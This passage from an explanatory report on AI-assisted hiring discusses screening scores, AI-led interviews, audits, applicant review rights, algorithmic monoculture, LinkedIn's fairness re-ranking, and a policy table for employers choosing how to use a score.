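The employer also has to validate the procedure it actually uses. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, used the same models to screen 600 constructed résumé–job pairs in two ways. In one, the model judged each pair in a single call. In the other, one AI agent represented the employer and another the candidate, and they exchanged evidence before deciding. With GPT-5.5, the single call advanced 33.3% of applications and the two agents advanced 39.3%, but the agents also rejected some that the single call had passed. No threshold on the single-call score reproduced the set of applications that the two agents consistently selected. A vendor that changes the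 steps around its model may therefore change who gets through, even if the model stays the same.

### Collecting better evidence than a résumé

If the score is weak, the résumé itself may be the problem. Aka and colleagues tested interviews in which an AI asks candidates about the skills a job needs and writes a report for the recruiter. In their first experiment, all 1,108 candidates completed the interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. A hiring manager then assessed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen them, and passed 46% of those shortlisted with a report and 29% of those shortlisted from the résumé and a résumé score.

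That gap has a wide margin of error, from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, in a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants, found a similar gap that could still be due to chance. Both experiments covered junior technical jobs, where the authors expect the method to help most. Two of the four authors work for the company that sells it.

Zhao and Wei describe a larger trial by Jabarian and Henkel, which randomised 67,056 eligible applications at a recruitment provider. AI-led interviews resulted in 12% more job offers than interviews by people, and 18% more starters who stayed at least a month. Humans still made the final decisions.

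The interviews take up a lot of applicants' time. They last 30 to 40 minutes in the system that Aka and colleagues studied, and 75% of the people invited didn't complete one. At that rate, 100 of the 400 payroll applicants would finish an interview, spending roughly 58 hours in total, more than four times what the recruiter would need to read every résumé. The interview requirement would also act as a filter, because the other 300 would drop out before anyone had assessed them.

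### Disclosure, audits and a route to review

An employer that treats the score as a filter should write down the cutoff and tell applicants about it before they apply. A useful notice states that software ranks the applications, which requirements count, and roughly how many applications a person will read. Applicants learn almost nothing from a statement like "We may use technology to support our recruitment."

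The written cutoff shouldn't depend on differences smaller than the scoring error. In the payroll example, 19 people scored within three points below the cutoff, and a recruiter could read all their applications in 38 minutes.

Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews. The most useful figure in these reviews is the impact ratio at the actual cutoff. The vendor needs checking too. Zhao and Wei report that the ICO issued almost 300 recommendations when it audited suppliers of recruitment AI in 2024, and that it found tools that let recruiters filter by protected characteristics or that inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity.

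UK applicants can request a human review. To make that review useful, the employer should reject people while interview places are still open and tell them which requirements the software marked as missing. An applicant can then point out, for example, that a certificate marked as missing is on page two. The reviewer should read the application without seeing the score and have the power to add the applicant to the interview list.

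Review requests are a poor way to find errors. Confident applicants and those who know the rules are probably more likely to ask for a review, and applicants can't contest a parsing mistake they never hear about. Random checks of rejected applications will catch mistakes that affect people who don't ask.

Even if one employer does everything right, applicants can suffer when many employers share an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied four million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened for many employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection every time, more than chance would produce. Some of them may have been unsuited to all ten jobs. But recruiters at ten separate firms would at least make different mistakes, whereas a shared algorithm can repeat one mistake at all of them.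 Employers can reduce this risk by setting their own criteria and filling a few interview places at random.

### Re-ranking the list by group

If an audit finds that one group rarely reaches the top of the list, the employer could adjust the order directly. LinkedIn did this in 2018 for recruiters searching its members' profiles. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the method, which runs after the usual model has scored everyone.

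The software first sets a target equal to the share of men and women among all members who match the recruiter's search. It then fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its target share, the next position goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining member. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining member of any group that hasn't reached its maximum. With a 50/50 target, the top 40 on the payroll list would have 20 people from each group instead of 28 from group A and 12 from group B.

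LinkedIn tested this for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the adjusted lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The less represented gender's share of the top 100 was typically about 23% below its target before the change and about 1% below it afterwards. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed detectably. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of its recruiter product.

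The experiment shows that a company can change who appears at the top of the ranking without recruiters using the product less. It doesn't show that more women got interviews or jobs, because Geyik and colleagues measured messages. An employer that copied the method would still have 360 unread applications. The order within each group would stay the same, so a payroll officer whose certificate the parser missed would remain near the bottom of their group.

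Re-ranking also requires knowing each person's group, and somebody has to choose the target. LinkedIn based its target on the people who matched the search, so if the search terms unfairly excluded women, the target for women would be too low. Li and colleagues also note that reserving interview places by race or gender often faces legal challenges. Removing a criterion that disadvantages one group and has little to do with the job is usually a better first step.

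### Which policy to choose

An employer can start by multiplying the number of applicants left after the knockout rules by the minutes needed to read each application. If recruiters have that much time, the employer doesn't need a filter. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much the employer knows about the score.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Recruiters can read everything, for example 60 applications in two hours | Keep the score informational, shuffle the list and show the score only after a first judgement |
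| They can't, and nobody has tested the score | Hide the score, read as many applications as time allows in random order, and tell applicants that chance decides which ones |
| They can't, and the score finds more qualified people than random order does | Use wide bands with random order inside and a quota from each, and disclose and audit the score as a filter |
| They can't, and the score also predicts job results without an unjustified gap between groups | Set a written cutoff, read those just below it, offer a review and keep a few random interview places |
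| The score does no better than random order | Switch it off |

The payroll employer belongs in the second row because it has 400 applicants, two hours of reading time and a score that only the vendor has tested. The recruiter can still read 60 randomly chosen applications in two hours and, if one in five applicants is acceptable, has a more than 90% chance of finding eight people to interview. Comparing the recruiter's judgements on those 60 with their hidden scores would also give the employer its first evidence on whether to give the score a larger role.
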